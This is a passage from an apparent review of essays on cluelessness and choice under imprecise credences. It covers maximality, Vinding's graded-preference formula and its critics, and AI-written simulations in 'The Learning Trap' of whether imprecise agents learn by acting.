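It is hard to tell which acts the theorem rules out. The essay suggested comparing an act with slightly different versions of it. It argued that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation must be the wrong choice, because nobody could conclude by reflection alone that giving $5 is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. A reader pointed out that the three might be equally good, and the author conceded that the test fails. In the example above, an option that saved 50 lives for certain would never be the single best choice, but no mixture would beat it under every assignment.

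Clifton also objected that the coin toss leads to inconsistent choices. Once the coin has landed, the person holds one of the two gambles and no longer has a reason to prefer it to saving one life. He also thought that being best under one assignment counts for little if the act is terrible under another. In his view, an act that common-sense morality strongly recommends should be permissible even if no assignment ranks it first.

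The example counts against the cautious choice, saving one life, only because the gambles do no harm when they fail. If each gamble killed 100 people when it failed, the coin toss would have an expected value of zero under every assignment, and saving one life would be better. Someone choosing between two irreversible policies that could each end in disaster therefore gains nothing by tossing a coin, and can still have a reason to wait.

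### Graded preferences

Magnus Vinding shared second place for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which argues that one act can be better than another to a degree. If an act's expected value ranges from L, which is below zero, to H, which is above zero, Vinding suggests measuring how much better it is than doing nothing by

D = (H + L) / (H − L).

The result is between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when nearly all of the range is above zero, and 0 when the range extends equally far above and below zero. The bednets in the last example range from −800 to 1,200 once the 200 lives are included, so they score 0.2. The fund ranges from −700 to 1,300 and scores 0.3. Vinding's method therefore slightly favours the fund, although bracketing favours the nets.

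Vinding recommends research to improve these estimates, together with flexible resources such as money and capable people. New discoveries have often overturned the case for a particular large project, but less often shown that saving or research was a mistake. If people expect more surprises, they have reason to look for them and keep resources ready.

One reader added that waiting can also make money go further. With AI, some software projects need only a fraction of the people they once did. But some opportunities disappear, and nobody can count on cheaper technology later if it depends on somebody doing the expensive work now.

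Savers also face the risk that their own values will change. Vinding replies that adults' values are fairly stable, and cites studies showing that those who care more than others about people's welfare tend to continue doing so. The studies suggest that people keep their position relative to their peers, but a whole generation's values could still change together. They also cover only a single lifetime, so they provide little evidence about who will control a fund in 300 years.

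DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can know the ends of such ranges well enough to use the formula. If the fund's lower end were −1,000 instead of −700, it would score about 0.13 and rank below the nets. Vinding accepts that some options will be too close to rank, but sees no reason why uncertain side effects should make all comparisons impossible. He suggests starting with the strategies that seem best and worst, since the difference between them is more likely to be clear.

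Clifton raised a more technical problem. The method can reverse its ranking of two acts when something happens that neither act affects. Suppose there are four reasonable assignments. For each one, the next table gives the expected values of act A, act B, and an event that will happen whichever act someone chooses.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
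| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Unrelated event | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A with the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A has the higher midpoint without the event and B has the higher midpoint with it, although the difference between A and B is the same under every assignment. Vinding, who supplied the example, thinks such a reversal may be defensible because people care about the total outcome. But the reversal is a serious drawback for long-term decisions, because a donor's choice between nets and a fund could depend on distant events that neither option can influence. Vinding offers the formula only as an illustration, and another graded rule might avoid the problem.

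### The Learning Trap

Graded preferences favour doing research before acting, but sometimes people can learn only by acting. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an essay posted in July, reports computer simulations of this problem. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model, wrote the whole essay and designed and coded the simulations. dan.pandori, a software engineer, chose the argument from several the model proposed, read the code and reproduced the results.

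The first simulation has ten projects, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. At each of 500 steps, an agent picks a project or the safe option and gets imperfect information about how good its choice was. The simulation ran 300 times with four kinds of agent.

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Uses a single set of probabilities and acts when a project looks better than the safe option | About 661 |
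| Imprecise, picks freely | Picks at random among the options that maximality permits | About 670 |
| Imprecise, plays safe | Acts only if a project looks good under every assignment | 0 |
| Random | Picks any project | Near 0 |

The agent that played safe did not act in any of the 300 runs. Its initial range of estimates for each project included both positive and negative values, so it chose the safe option, learned nothing and had no reason to change. The agent that picked freely started with the same beliefs. Maximality permitted all eleven options at first, but fewer than two on average by step 100.

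The cautious agent's rule guarantees that it will never act, so the 300 runs add nothing to its result. The agent that picked freely, however, did as well as the precise agent, which shows that imprecise credences need not lead to worse results when people get regular feedback and can abandon a bad project.

The second simulation removed the feedback. An agent chose once between two acts with equal and opposite values, using a best guess unrelated to the truth. Over 200,000 trials, it did no better than a coin toss. *The Learning Trap* concedes that DiGiovanni is right about decisions of this kind.

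A third model compares staying in a familiar area of work, which yields 1 per step, with exploring an unfamiliar one. If the new area is good, it yields 2 per step. If it is bad, the explorer loses 50 once and goes back. With 10 steps left, exploring is better if the new area has more than an 84% chance of being good, but with 500 steps left, that threshold falls to 9%. An agent whose credences range from 15% to 90% should therefore explore when it has 500 steps left, even under maximality.

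DiGiovanni objected that he had never recommended doing nothing, since doing nothing is also incomparable with the alternatives. He argued that exploring may reveal some new considerations but not all of those that decide whether an act is good. He added that nobody knows how many steps are left, so an agent can't be sure it will have time to benefit from what it learns.

The simulations show how a decision rule performs in worlds whose workings the designer has already chosen. They cannot show which of these worlds is most like ours, and more runs would not help. A charity that distributes nets gets feedback within a few years, as in the first simulation, but it will never learn whether the nets were good for people a million years from now.

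The third model also assumes that an explorer who finds something bad can go back. Suppose the first contact with a bad area also destroyed the familiar one, so the explorer lost everything they would have earned there as well as the 50. With 500 steps left, exploring would be better only if the new area had more than about a 52% chance of being good. More time would never lower that threshold below 50%, because the explorer would also have more to lose.
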